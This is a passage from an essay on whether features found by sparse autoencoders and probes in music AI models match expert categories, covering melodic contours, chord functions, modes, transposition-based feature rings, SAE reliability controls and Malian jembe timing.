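Huron found that four types (ascending, descending, convex and concave) were common and that the five types with a level part were rare, at no more than 1.2% each. Cornelissen and colleagues show that a small tolerance for pitch differences is enough to produce this pattern. With a tolerance of zero, almost no phrase would have a level part, and with a tolerance of an octave, nearly every phrase would be level throughout. The types with a level part were therefore rare largely because of how "level" was defined.

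The researchers recommend the tolerance that spreads phrases as evenly as possible over the nine types, which means maximising the entropy of the types. For their combined collection, this tolerance is 1.4 semitones. The rule has the advantage of being explicit, but it is also a convention. If a tradition really did avoid level phrases, a rule that favours even frequencies would tend to hide that. A tolerance based on which differences matter to singers would be better, but it would still be a tolerance for one purpose.

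The researchers prefer to compare average contours without any types. The German phrases and the chants had arched averages, while the Chinese average was descending, or level and then descending. They consider the Chinese result a counterexample to the strict claim that melodies everywhere tend to be arched. The comparison also shows that real differences between traditions can be found without a typology.

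### Why four clusters looked familiar

In 2025 Goldstein and colleagues had apparently reached the opposite conclusion. They used k-means, a standard clustering method, on a large collection of folk songs and reported four common shapes: ascending, descending, convex and concave. These are the four common types in Huron's typology, so clustering and expert judgment appeared to have produced the same categories.

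K-means requires the analyst to choose the number of clusters, k. It then places k centres so as to minimise

the sum, over all contours x, of ‖x − c(x)‖²,

where c(x) is the centre nearest to x. It will divide any data into four groups if asked, whether or not there are gaps between them. The usual methods of choosing k gave Goldstein and colleagues no convincing answer, so they chose four because Huron had found four common types. The number of clusters was therefore not an independent confirmation.

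The shapes, however, did come from the algorithm, and Cornelissen and colleagues explain them mathematically. Melodies mostly move in small steps, so each pitch is close to the one before. For sequences with this property, the main ways in which examples differ from their average tend to resemble cosine waves, starting with the slowest. If t runs from 0 at the beginning of a phrase to 1 at the end, a contour is roughly

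pitch(t) ≈ average + a·cos(πt) + b·cos(2πt).

The first wave starts high and ends low, so positive values of a give descending phrases and negative values give ascending ones. The second starts high, dips in the middle and rises again, so positive values of b give concave phrases and negative values give convex ones. Most of the variation lies along these two dimensions. When there are no gaps in the data, k-means with four centres tends to put two near opposite ends of the first dimension and two near opposite ends of the second, which produces Huron's four shapes.

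Cornelissen and colleagues demonstrated this on the artificial melodies without clusters. K-means produced the same four shapes, and did so consistently on resampled data. Because these melodies have no clusters, that consistency, which would normally be reassuring, shows only that k-means gives stable results.

Agreement between an algorithm and experts can therefore be an artefact, which may go unnoticed because people rarely investigate a result that looks right. Suppose an SAE trained on a music model had features for rising, falling and arched phrases. An analyst would probably report that the model had learned Huron's categories. To support that claim, the analyst would have to show that the features did not also appear with artificial melodies that contain no distinct types.

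### Chord categories from Bach

Some musical categories emerge more convincingly from statistics. Western theorists sort chords by function. Tonic chords sound settled, dominant chords lead back to them, and subdominant chords, which include more than the chord on the fourth note of the scale, typically lead to dominant ones. In 2015 researchers tested this theory by treating it as a way to compress information.

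Their approach is related to the information bottleneck method. Tishby, Pereira and Bialek (1999), in *The Information Bottleneck Method*, define the relevant information in one thing as what it reveals about another. For chords X, one might care about Y, the chord that comes next. The aim is to find categories T that make

I(X; T) − β × I(T; Y)

as small as possible. The first term, complexity, is how much detail about the chords the categories keep. The second is how much they reveal about the next chord, and β sets how much that matters.

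In a hypothetical repertoire in C major, four chords are equally common. G major and B diminished always lead to C, while F major and D minor always lead to G. Identifying the exact chord takes 2 bits. Sorting the chords into {G, B diminished} and {F, D minor} takes 1 bit and is enough to predict the next chord perfectly. Sorting them into major chords, {G, F}, and the others, {B diminished, D minor}, also takes 1 bit but doesn't help predict the next chord.

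The researchers applied their method to Bach's hymn settings and to eleven previously published data sets, and mainly recovered the tonic, subdominant and dominant groups. This is better evidence than the four contour shapes, because the categories have to predict something outside themselves, and there would be nothing to predict if the chords were randomly shuffled.

But the agreement with theory was not entirely independent, because much of the work on Bach used chord labels from human analysts, who had already decided which notes belong to a chord and what its root is. The groups can also change with the settings and the data. An example in *Information bottleneck*, part of the documentation for the software package CategoricalTimeSeries, also uses Bach's chords. It groups the chords on the first and third notes of the scale together, and those on the fifth and seventh, as functional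 theory would, but it separates the chords on the second and fourth, which theorists usually group as subdominant. A musician could reasonably use either scheme, depending on how much detail is worth keeping.

### Modes that change with the period

Another group of researchers asked how many modes Western classical music has, without assuming that the answer is major and minor. They collected 13,402 pieces and recorded the share of each piece's total duration that went to each of the twelve notes, regardless of octave. To compare two pieces p and q, they moved q to all twelve possible keys and kept the smallest distance:

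distance(p, q) = the minimum over i of ‖p − q moved up by i semitones‖.

So two pieces in major keys are close together even if one is in C and the other in F sharp. The researchers reduced these distances to a two-dimensional map, tried two to six clusters for each period, and chose the number with the highest silhouette score.

| Period | Best number of modes |
|---|---|
| Renaissance (before 1649) | 4 |
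| Baroque (1649–1758) | 2 |
| Classical (1758–1817) | 2 |
| Early Romantic (1817–1856) | 2 |
| Late Romantic (after 1856) | 3 |

The two clusters in Baroque and Classical music matched major and minor. A separate statistical model, which assumed two modes but did not use the map, also recovered major and minor from the notes alone. The four Renaissance clusters resembled modes that theorists of the time described, though two of the clusters were very similar to each other.

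The evidence is less clear outside the Baroque and Classical periods. The procedure had to choose at least two clusters, because a silhouette score cannot be calculated for one. On the map, each Romantic period looked like one large cloud, so the researchers conclude that there was no clear division in the nineteenth century, despite the numbers in the table. The Renaissance result depends on treating a mode as the same in every key, but composers at the time associated modes with particular notes. The map can also be misleading, as when it split one Renaissance mode into two clusters that were close together in the original data.

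Even with these limits, the study shows that major and minor describe some Western music well and the rest poorly. An SAE feature that crossed major and minor would be more surprising in a model trained on Mozart than in one trained on Wagner. However, this does not establish pluralism, because pluralists hold that there are several right ways to sort the same pieces, and the study compared different pieces.

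The same pieces can be sorted into major and minor or placed on a scale between the two. Eerola and Schutz (2025), in *Major-minorness in tonal music*, use a scale and compare a computer model of this scale with experts' ratings. A librarian cataloguing symphonies needs the two categories, but a psychologist studying how music conveys emotion may learn more from the scale, since two pieces in major keys can differ in how major they sound.

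### Whether a taxonomy can be wrong

If every taxonomy suits some purpose, none could be wrong and a mismatch would never matter. Magnus, in *Scientific Enquiry and Natural Kinds*, calls this kind of worry "the menace of triviality". The worry is serious because purposes are easy to find. For example, one could sort four chords in C major by grouping G major with D minor and B diminished with F major. This grouping looks arbitrary, since it predicts nothing about the next chord and does not separate major chords from others. But it does separate chords whose roots are open strings on a violin (G and D) from chords whose roots are not (B and F), which could matter to a violinist.

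A taxonomy can still be wrong for a given purpose. If someone wants to predict the next chord, the violinist's grouping is worse than the functional one because it is just as complex and gives no information about that chord. A taxonomy fails if another that is no more complex gives more information about what the user wants to know. This standard only works if the user names the purpose beforehand, because an analyst who starts with a puzzling feature and then looks for something it predicts will usually find something among thousands of possibilities.

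People can also draw false conclusions from an acceptable taxonomy. Sorting phrases by Huron's method at a tolerance of 0.2 semitones is fine as long as everyone knows the tolerance, but it would be a mistake to conclude from the results that singers avoid level phrases. Similarly, a pluralist can defend sorting recordings by their exact tuning, which might help an archivist date them, but a genre classifier that depends on tuning is still faulty.

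Another objection concerns the word "real". In *Last Chance Saloons for Natural Kind Realism*, Chakravartty (2022) argues that theories that define kinds by their usefulness to people are defensible but fit conventionalism rather than traditional realism about kinds. Dupré would answer that cedar resists rot whatever carpenters want. Both points seem right, because the decision to build a category on certain properties depends on people's interests even though the properties themselves do not. In *Natural Kinds*, Hacking (2007) goes further and denies that natural kinds form a single class. His example is a light, strong material that matters to police officers because it stops bullets, to canoeists because it withstands rocks, and to scientists because of its structure.

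A taxonomy's purpose can be a bad one. Dupré argues that classifications typically carry values, and music theory provides an example. Alexandre-Étienne Choron and François-Joseph Fétis introduced the idea of different "tonalities" in the nineteenth century to rank ancient and modern music as well as to sort it. A taxonomy built for ranking can describe scales accurately and still be a poor choice for a study meant to treat traditions equally.

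Some categories nevertheless depend less than others on any one purpose. Franklin-Hall (2015), in *Natural Kinds as Categorical Bottlenecks*, proposes that natural kinds are the categories that serve a wide range of agents whose aims and abilities differ from ours, as well as serving us. The octave would do well by this standard, because singers, instrument makers and acousticians all have reasons to use it. "Quantised pop piano" would probably do badly. MusicGen's agreement with musicians is weaker evidence that a category is natural than the agreement of an agent that had learned independently, because MusicGen learned from human music and written descriptions of it.

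## Does the feature come from the music, the model or the method?

A learned feature can come from a musician's habit, a quirk in the network's training, or the sparsity term in an SAE. An analyst has to find out which of these produced the feature before deciding whether a mismatch reveals a poor textbook category or a new concept, because a feature that an SAE would create from almost any activations is not evidence about music.

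Lin and Xia, who found the ring of features that tracks the subdominant, varied the model and parts of their method to see how the changes affected the ring. Their study is therefore a good case for tracing a mismatch to its source.

### Three SAEs a semitone apart

An ordinary SAE produces an unordered list of features. It may have one feature for C major chords and another for C sharp major chords, but nothing marks them as related. Lin and Xia looked for such relations by transposing music, which means moving every note up or down by the same amount. A C major chord becomes a C sharp major chord when moved up one semitone and a C major chord an octave higher when moved up twelve, while a drum pattern stays the same.

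The researchers studied two models, MuQ and MusicFM, which learn from unlabeled recordings. Both have 12 layers, and each layer represents each 25th of a second of sound with 1,024 numbers. The researchers trained their SAEs on 326 songs from Slakh2100, a collection of MIDI arrangements played by software instruments, with no singing. They chose the songs to cover the 24 major and minor keys about equally.

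The researchers made copies of each 30-second clip, pitched a semitone apart, and ran three neighbouring copies at a time through the model. Each of the three copies had its own SAE. Independent SAEs would number their features differently, so the researchers made the three SAEs share one selection of active features. At each moment, the method scales the three SAEs' activations to a common size and finds the highest value that each feature number reaches in any of them. In the main experiments, it keeps the 48 feature numbers with the highest values active in all three SAEs and sets the rest to zero.

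Suppose feature 7 is active when the lowest copy contains a C major chord. Feature 7 of the next SAE then has to help reconstruct the same moment in its own copy, where the chord is C sharp major. With training, features with the same number in neighboring SAEs tend to represent the same kind of chord, one semitone apart. Lin and Xia stress that some features will not follow this pattern.

The next step is to find, for each feature in the middle SAE, another feature in that SAE that represents the same thing one semitone higher. Let l, m and u stand for the feature directions in the SAEs for the lower, middle and upper copies. If feature i of the middle SAE represents C major, feature i of the upper SAE should represent C sharp major, so a feature j of the middle SAE with a direction like uᵢ is a good candidate. Feature j of the lower SAE should then represent C major, like mᵢ. The method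 combines the two comparisons:

s(i, j) = ½ × [cos(uᵢ, mⱼ) + cos(mᵢ, lⱼ)],

where cos, the cosine similarity, is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. The j with the highest score becomes the successor of i, unless even the better of its two similarities falls below a threshold.

Some features are their own successors, as a feature for a drum pattern should be. Others form chains that break off, and a few form chains that return to their starting point, making a ring. This step uses no labels or recordings. A listener then has to identify only one or a few members of a ring, because the rest can be worked out from their order.

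Both models had a ring of twelve features for major chords and another for minor chords. On Chinese pop songs, with the times of the chord changes supplied, MuQ's rings gave the right root (the note a chord is named after) for 85.3% of the music, compared with 84.2% for a probe trained on labelled chords. Chord labels still played a small part in the rings' success. The researchers used a probe trained on labels that a program had generated from the MIDI files to choose which saved version of the SAEs to analyse.

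### A subdominant without a tonic

MuQ also had a ring that was harder to explain. In a piece in B flat major, one of its twelve features was active only during E flat chords, the subdominant. Other features in the ring were active only during the subdominant chords of other major keys. Theorists define a key by its tonic, so Lin and Xia expected rings for the tonic and for the dominant, the fifth note of the scale, but they found neither.

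To test how well the ring tracks key, they averaged its activations over each song, took the strongest feature as the subdominant and worked out the tonic from it. They counted relative keys, such as C major and A minor, as the same answer. That leaves 12 possible answers, so random guessing would be right about 8% of the time.

They compared the ring with a probe trained to detect the same subdominant chords. They also trained an ordinary SAE without transposed copies and picked the 12 features whose encoder weights were most like the probe's. The table gives the percentage of songs each method got right. FMAKv2 and GTZAN contain many genres, and GiantSteps contains electronic dance music.

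| Model and method | FMAKv2 | GTZAN | GiantSteps |
|---|---|---|---|
| MuQ, subdominant ring | 56.9 | 51.6 | 50.5 |
| MuQ, ordinary SAE | 56.6 | 48.8 | 47.2 |
| MuQ, probe | 54.7 | 48.8 | 47.7 |
| MusicFM, ordinary SAE | 35.1 | 30.6 | 26.0 |
| MusicFM, probe | 50.9 | 48.3 | 40.9 |

The ordinary SAE did almost as well as the ring on MuQ. It had no transposed copies and no shared selection of features, so neither seems to have created the subdominant features.

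MusicFM had no subdominant ring, and its best-matching SAE features scored 15 to 18 points below the probe. Yet on GTZAN the probe did equally well with both models, so the information was available in MusicFM too, but no small set of SAE features carried it as well as in MuQ. If Western music were enough to produce subdominant features, both models should have them. A theorist who saw only MuQ's results might conclude that the subdominant defines a key better than the tonic does, but the finding may reflect how MuQ learned more than it reflects the music.

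The ring also represents something narrower than key. Lin and Xia made 96 artificial clips covering every major and minor key and four families of instruments. Each clip had ten seconds of scales followed by twenty seconds of chords. The ring indicated the key only where there was a subdominant chord. People can easily tell a key from its scale, but the researchers found no evidence that the model could.

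The seven notes that C major and A minor share form a chain of fifths, F–C–G–D–A–E–B, with F at one end. The ring tends to mark F chords in both keys, so it may indicate which seven notes are in use rather than a chord's role relative to a home note. The scores in the table don't show which is correct, because they count C major and A minor as the same answer.

### What a probe may assemble

Lin and Xia also trained probes to detect tonic and dominant chords. The probes detected both, but the signals were weaker than for the subdominant. None of the SAE features closest to these probes worked as a tonic or dominant feature.

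Their explanation is that the model has no separate concept of the tonic and that the probe puts one together from other information. To show that this is possible, they calculated keys from the chord rings with a simple rule. For a major key, the score was

M₀ + 0.4 M₅ + 0.4 M₇ + 0.1 × (the larger of m₂ and m₉),

where M and m are the strengths of the major and minor chords, and the small numbers count semitones above the proposed tonic. In C major, the rule gives most weight to C chords, less to F and G chords, and a little to D minor or A minor. With MuQ's rings it found the exact key, out of all 24, for 64.1% of the songs in FMAKv2, 58.7% in GTZAN and 62.4% in GiantSteps. These scores are higher than the subdominant ring's, on a harder task. They are also not far below those of S-KEY, a specialised key-detection program, which got 64.9%, 65.5% and 64.4%.

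So researchers can work out the key from a model that has no feature for it. But the rule contains music theory, because the researchers chose its weights to favour the chords that theorists consider central to a key. A probe gets its weights from labels that reflect the same theory.

If a probe detects a raga that no SAE feature matches, the SAE may have missed a concept that the model represents. Alternatively, the model may represent only notes and phrases, which the probe combines into the raga. In that case, the mismatch between the model's features and the expert category would be a real property of the model, and the probe's success would make it easy to miss.

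However, the evidence that this happened with the tonic is incomplete. The rule adds up chords over 30 seconds or more, while the tonic probe works on a 25th of a second at a time, so the rule does not show how the probe works. The probe's target was also unusual. In minor keys, which made up about half of the training songs, it had to detect the tonic of the relative major, for example C chords in A minor. A probe for A chords in A minor might have found a stronger signal. The absence of a tonic ring is better evidence, because the search for rings did not depend on this target.

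### Why the rings have twelve members

Lin and Xia concede that the rings may have twelve members because the copies of the music were a semitone apart. A feature tied to pitch should come back to its starting point after an octave, so

number of features in the ring = 1200 / (size of each step in cents).

Steps of 100 cents give 12. Steps of 50 cents should give 24, provided that the model distinguishes pitches that finely.

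The size of the transposition step matters for music in other tunings. The seven equal steps of a Thai scale are about 171 cents each, so a melody moved up by 100 cents no longer fits the original scale. The feature for a Thai note might then have no successor, and the analyst would find only broken chains. Alternatively, SAEs trained on the transposed copies might develop features for pitches outside the Thai scale, and these features might form a ring of twelve even though the scale has seven notes. If the melodies were moved in steps of 171 cents, the method could find a ring of seven in the same model.

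The size of the step does not explain why the features in MuQ's ring respond to subdominant chords, or why MusicFM has no such ring. The method may have determined how many features are in the ring but not what they respond to.

### Different seeds, different features

SAE training starts from random weights set by a number called the seed. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained SAEs on the same model and data, changing only the seed. In one case, SAEs with about 131,000 features, trained on part of the language model Llama 3 8B, shared only 30% of their features. SAEs with a fixed limit on the number of active features were less stable across seeds than those with a penalty. Lin and Xia's SAEs and those for MusicGen have such a limit.

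An unstable feature can still be part of a reproducible structure. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026) estimated the probability that each feature would reappear in a newly trained SAE. The stable features carried most of the information needed to rebuild the activations and preserve the model's predictions. Unstable features had little effect individually and mostly responded to rare, superficial patterns in the text. Together, however, they covered a small region of the activation space, called a subspace, that recurred across seeds, although SAEs trained with different seeds divided it into features differently.

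For example, vibrato, a regular wavering of pitch, varies in speed and width. One SAE might have a feature for speed and another for width, which are a singing teacher's categories. An SAE trained with another seed might instead have one feature for fast, wide vibrato and another for slow, wide vibrato, each combining the teacher's two categories. Both pairs of features could describe the same variation, so the mismatch would depend on the seed. An analyst could avoid this by comparing the teacher's categories with the whole subspace.

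Stability across seeds is not enough either, since an SAE can miss most of the true features. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) built artificial activations from 3,200 known features, with about 20 active at a time. As in real data, some features were much more common than others. Four types of SAE each captured about 71% of the variation in the activations. But three recovered only 7 to 9% of the true features, and the fourth, which limits the number of active features in every example, recovered 43%. Almost all the recovered features were among the most common.

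If SAEs behave this way on music models, a model could represent a rare Carnatic ornament clearly without the SAE having any feature for it. The analyst would then find that the SAE's features did not match the experts' categories, even though the model's own representation did.

### Features from untrained networks

Korznikov and colleagues also tested SAEs on real language models after fixing some of the SAEs' parts at random values. In one version, each feature's direction had to stay close to its random starting point. The restricted SAEs scored almost as well as ordinary ones on standard tests. On an interpretability test, in which a language model describes a feature and then uses the description to predict where the feature is active, restricted SAEs scored 0.87 and ordinary ones scored 0.90. On a test of detecting labelled concepts with a few features, restricted SAEs scored 0.69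 and ordinary ones scored 0.72.

The comparison is slightly unfair to ordinary SAEs, because "close" meant a cosine similarity of at least 0.8. A direction can meet that threshold and still have a similarity of 0.6 to something learned in training, so this version was only partly random. The results still show that a good interpretability score is weak evidence that an SAE has found the model's own categories.

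A stricter test randomises the model rather than the SAE. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) reports such a test on Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. The researchers trained SAEs on these models and on copies whose weights they had replaced with random numbers. In many cases, the random models' features got interpretability scores close to those of the trained models, especially at larger sizes. As a control, the researchers fed a trained model random noise in place of each word, and the scores fell to about chance.

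A random network can have interpretable features because it still turns different inputs into different activations. If a word always produces roughly the same activations, an SAE can find a feature for that word even though the network has learned nothing about it. Heap and colleagues measured how many different words activated each feature, and found that features in later layers responded to a wider range of words in trained models but remained tied to one word or a few in random models.

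Many musical features could arise in the same way. The audio of a harpsichord already differs from that of a flute, so an SAE might find a harpsichord feature even in an untrained version of MusicGen. A feature for subdominant chords would be more surprising there, because it has to depend on the music around the chord. An E flat chord is the subdominant in B flat major but the tonic in E flat major. The result may not carry over directly from language to music, however. Heap and colleagues mention a study of chess in which SAEs found considerably more meaningful structure in trained models than in random ones.

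### Einstein and the blue square

Even an SAE that works well on a trained model may not identify a single correct set of features. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, call a set of features canonical if it is unique, it is complete and its units cannot be divided further. They tested completeness by comparing SAEs of different sizes for the language model GPT-2. An SAE with 1,536 features had 657 that were unlike any in an SAE with 768 features. Adding such features to the smaller SAE generally improved its reconstructions, so the smaller SAE was missing information.

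The larger SAEs had a different problem. If a model represents three colours and three shapes, a small SAE can use six features, one for each colour and each shape, and a blue square activates two of them. A larger SAE can use nine, one for each combination, so a blue square activates only one. The sparsity penalty favours the nine combined features, even though "blue" and "square" are the more basic units.

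To see whether this happens in practice, Leask and colleagues trained a second SAE, which they call a meta-SAE, on the feature directions of an SAE with 49,152 features. The meta-SAE approximated each direction by combining about four of 2,304 more general features. A feature for Albert Einstein broke down into science, famous people, Germany, astronomy, electricity and words starting with a capital E. In a test on 1,000 features, a language model given descriptions of the parts picked the original feature from five options 73% of the time, where chance is 20%. But the meta-SAE accounted for only 55% of the variation in the directions. It is also a sparse autoencoder itself, so it may be biased toward certain ways of dividing features.

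MusicGen's feature for quantised piano in pop ballads could be a combination, like the blue square. A meta-SAE might split it into an instrument, a production method and a mood, in which case the apparent new category would be a side effect of the penalty or limit on active features. But the feature comes from one of the smaller SAEs, where combinations should be less common. Leask and colleagues advise choosing an SAE's size to suit the task, and they are unsure whether canonical units exist.

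### The case for neurons

Researchers can avoid choosing an SAE's size or seed by studying the model's own neurons instead. A neuron is a unit inside a layer that computes one number and, when active, adds a fixed direction to the activations passed to the next layer. Researchers turned to SAEs partly because neurons seemed to respond to unrelated things. For example, one neuron in an image model responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars.

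In the October 2026 essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, argues that this was mostly a misreading. Cammarata counts a neuron's positive and negative activations separately and estimates that in the language model Qwen3-32B, about 90% of these "poles" have one main job and about 7% have two related jobs. A neuron's history explains many of the odd combinations. For example, one neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and eventually "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". Cammarata acknowledges that the percentages depend on what counts as one job and on how many of the weaker activations one considers.

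In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, a technical companion to the essay, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) studied a related model that uses only selected neurons for each word. When they switched off the weakest 92.2% of the selected neurons' activations, the model's prediction error rose by only 2.9%. Short descriptions of neurons predicted with 95% accuracy whether they would be active in a passage, but the researchers used random text for comparison, which is easy to rule out. They accept that some neurons have unrelated roles.

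Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, published by Anthropic, looked at what neurons add to the model's output. One neuron was active for both a password-cracking program and the author of the fourth Gospel. The inputs had little in common, but in both cases the neuron made the word "John" more likely, as in John the Ripper and the apostle John. A neuron added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or less of the cases the researchers sampled.

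The same could happen in music. A neuron active in both a flute solo and a drum break would seem to cross categories, but it might have the same effect in both, such as making a pause more likely.

A group posting as inneratom-ai (2026) challenges the argument for neurons in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, which repeats the switching-off experiment on 23 models. To stay within the same 2.9% rise in error, larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons but a larger number of them. In the Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% to 21.5%, while the number per word (or part of a word) rose from about 14,000 to 286,000. An explanation that involves 286,000 neurons is hard to follow, even though each neuron may be easy to describe.

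Linsefors (2026), in *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, thinks that neurons may well be free of superposition but that the activations passed between layers are not. Those activations have to carry the results of many neurons in far fewer numbers. SAEs for music models generally decompose these activations, so they would still be needed even if the neurons were free of superposition.

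All this evidence comes from language and image models, and we do not yet know whether the neurons of MuQ or MusicGen are as easy to describe. If they are, they could help check SAE features, because a category that also appeared as a neuron would be hard to attribute to the SAE. It could still be a peculiarity of the model, since a neuron may respond to an odd combination of inputs simply because of how it developed during training. Neurons are also not always the best tool for detecting a known category. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap report that neurons usually detected harmful text less well than classifiers trained on labels, though they steered models about as well as trained methods did.

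### An SAE with a distinction built in

Researchers can also build an expert distinction into the method on purpose. Philosophers and musicologists have long debated which features of a performance belong to the work and which belong to the performer's interpretation. *Dual-Contrastive Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Features of Musical Interpretation* describes an SAE for MusicGen with two branches, one for the identity of the work and one for variation between performances. The method uses labels that identify the work in each recording. The recordings were of classical works, jazz standards and covers of pop songs.

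The researchers designed the SAE to have two branches, so the existence of the branches is no evidence that MusicGen separates works from performances. It is more informative that the performance branch developed structure related to who was playing, although the labels did not name the performers. Moving the activations along this branch's directions could change the apparent performer of generated music while preserving the work. This suggests that the activations contain something like a performer's style. But performers also tend to record on particular instruments in particular studios, so the branch may have learned the sound of the recording.

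The labels also determine in advance the answer to the philosophical question of whether notes belong to the work or the performance. Two recordings of a Beethoven sonata share almost all their notes, while two recordings of a jazz standard may share little beyond a melody and a chord sequence. An SAE that learns from such labels should assign most notes to the work in classical music and many to the performance in jazz. That matches how musicians in each tradition talk, but the match could come entirely from how cataloguers sort recordings.

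A simple control would shuffle the work labels, so that each supposed work was a random collection of recordings, and train the SAE again. If the performance branch still had structure related to performers, that structure would not depend on the division into works. Another control would replace works with another grouping, such as record labels or decades. If those groupings produced two equally convincing branches, the split between work and performance would not be special to the model.

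### Separating the three sources

A researcher can test whether the method is responsible by changing it while keeping the model and the music the same. Lin and Xia trained their SAEs with several seeds and got similar scores for chords and keys. They found the major, minor and subdominant structures with all four seeds they examined in detail, but only after allowing each feature up to ten links in each direction. The strict version, with one link each way, did not always give the same rings. They also found the subdominant ring, with about the same score, when they trained the SAEs on real pop recordings with singing. So the content of the ring does not seem to depend on the seed or on the synthetic songs. A step of 50 cents would test the ring's length.

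An analysis can give the same result each time it is repeated because every version has the same bias. K-means, for example, repeatedly found the same four melodic shapes in melodies that had no types. Applying the method to data without the pattern is a better control than repeating the analysis. For the subdominant ring, one could shuffle the chords in the training songs and run the music through MuQ. If the SAEs still learned a ring that seemed to track the subdominant, the ring would not depend on the order of the chords.

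To test the model's contribution, the researcher keeps the method and changes the model. An untrained copy of MuQ would show which rings appear without learning. The chord rings might still appear, since transposing a chord changes its sound in a regular way, but the subdominant ring should disappear if it depends on learned context. Training a second MuQ from a different seed would take a lot of compute, but it would show whether the subdominant ring was an accident of one training run. If the ring also appeared in models with different designs, it would be less likely to be a quirk of MuQ. However, models with similar training data or audio preprocessing can share errors, so agreement among them is weaker evidence.

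Changing the music while keeping the model and the method fixed shows what the feature responds to. The same recording of an F major chord could follow a passage in C major, F major or B flat major, where theorists would call it the subdominant, the tonic or the dominant. If the feature were active only after the passage in C major, it would depend on the key and not just on the chord. Replacing the F major chord with a D minor chord, which often has the same function in C major, would show whether the feature responds to the function or only to the root.

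The final check needs no model. A researcher could use songs with labelled chords and keys to calculate how reliably each chord indicates which seven notes a song uses. If F chords are an especially reliable sign of the notes that C major and A minor share, MuQ has learned a real regularity of Western music, and researchers would still need to explain why MusicFM lacks dedicated features for it. If F chords are no more informative than C or G chords, the preference for the subdominant probably comes from MuQ.

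## Do performers and listeners make the distinction?

A model can learn a real regularity in music that the musicians do not treat as a distinction. Every recording contains far more measurable differences than its players and listeners care about. Before replacing an expert category with a measured pattern, researchers need to find out whether the people who make the music recognize that pattern as a category, which ethnomusicologists would call an emic category.

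Researchers have studied this closely for the jembe, a goblet-shaped drum from Mali and Guinea played with bare hands. Jembe ensembles accompany dancing at weddings and other celebrations. In the 1990s the German ethnomusicologist Rainer Polak worked as an apprentice drummer in Bamako, Mali's capital. He came to believe that the drummers there divide many beats unevenly, which most theories of African rhythm did not allow for.

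### The theory of the even pulse

Most theorists of African rhythm have assumed that a fast, even pulse runs beneath the drumming and divides each beat into two, three or four equal parts. Each player's pattern then consists of whole numbers of these small units. Theorists have called this pulse the "density referent" and the "elementary pulsation", among other names. But the pulse was itself an analyst's category. Polak (2010) points out in *Rhythmic Feel as Meter* that nobody had found it in the theories or experiences of African musicians.

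Performances never fit an even grid exactly, and theorists explained the difference in two ways. One explanation was the imprecision of human movement. The ethnomusicologist Gerhard Kubik argued in 1972 that players and listeners unconsciously correct such irregularities and hear an even series. The other explanation was expressive timing, in which a listener first sorts a rhythm into a simple category, such as two equal notes or a long note twice the length of a short one, and hears any remaining difference as expression. The Swedish musicologist Ingmar Bengtsson warned that such a "deviation" is only a departure from a mechanical norm that the analyst measures against.

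Measurement alone cannot easily refute either explanation, because any uneven pattern can be described as an even one plus a correction. But Kubik's claim can be tested. If listeners correct uneven timing, they should hardly notice when somebody replaces it with even timing.

Polak's own training suggested that the unevenness mattered. When he first studied in Bamako in 1991, he could not find a steady subdivision in his teachers' phrases, so he lost the beat and the patterns seemed to shift. He later found that jembe teachers in German-speaking countries even out the timing of most pieces for their students, who then have trouble adding the unevenness back. These experiences show how hard the patterns are for people who grew up with other music, but not how Malians hear them.

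### A beat divided 58:42

In *Timing and Meter in Mande Drumming from Mali*, Polak and London measured two other Malian drumming styles and found distinct long and short subdivisions. A common split was 58% of the beat for the long part and 42% for the short part.

At 120 beats per minute, a beat lasts 500 milliseconds (thousandths of a second), so these parts last 290 and 210 milliseconds. Two equal parts would last 250 milliseconds each, and parts in a 2:1 ratio would last 333 and 167. The stroke that divides the beat therefore comes 40 milliseconds later than in an even division and 43 milliseconds earlier than in a 2:1 division.

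Western notation has simple symbols for both of these alternatives but not for anything between them. A transcriber could get close by dividing the beat into seven equal parts and grouping them as four and three, which gives 286 and 214 milliseconds. But each part would last only 71 milliseconds, probably too short for anyone to feel as a pulse, so in practice the transcriber rounds to one of the two alternatives.

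The midpoint between even (50%) and 2:1 (66.7%) is 58.3%, so small variations in playing near that point determine whether a beat is rounded to even or to 2:1. Suppose the lengths of a drummer's long notes are normally distributed, with a mean of 58% of the beat and a standard deviation of 3 percentage points. A program that chose the nearer alternative would write about 54% of the beats as even and 46% as 2:1, although the drummer was playing one consistent pattern. A feature that detected this pattern would appear to cross two rhythmic categories.

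### Even and uneven pieces compared

In *Both Isochronous and Non-Isochronous Metrical Subdivision Afford Precise and Stable Ensemble Entrainment*, Polak, London and Jacoby (2016) analysed 15 recordings of three standard pieces from Bamako, with about 43,000 data points. Each drum had its own microphone, so they could time every player's strokes. All three pieces have a cycle of four beats with three subdivisions per beat. The performances speed up continuously and end 30 to 45% faster than they begin, so the researchers expressed the timing of each stroke as a share of its four-beat cycle.

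The beats were almost perfectly even. Within the beat, the subdivisions in Maraka were nearly equal, while Manjanin and Woloso had a short, a medium and a long one. In a passage of Manjanin that Polak had measured earlier, the three took 27%, 33% and 40% of the beat. In one cycle of that passage, at 192 beats per minute, the long subdivision lasted about 50 milliseconds more than the short one, and the average subdivision lasted just over 100 milliseconds.

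These patterns were very stable. The standard deviation of the subdivisions was roughly 2.5 to 3.5% of a beat. This slightly understates the true spread, because the researchers discarded the 2.8% of strokes that fell more than 10% of a beat before the average position or more than 7% after it. Most of these were ornaments.

If drummers aim for an even pulse and bend it for effect, their timing should be less consistent in the uneven pieces. The study tested this by comparing the pieces.

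| Piece | Subdivisions | Recordings | Average length of a beat at the end | Variability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maraka | nearly even | 6 | 325 ms | low |
| Woloso | uneven | 5 | 339 ms | not significantly different from Maraka |
| Manjanin | uneven | 4 | 303 ms | significantly higher than both |

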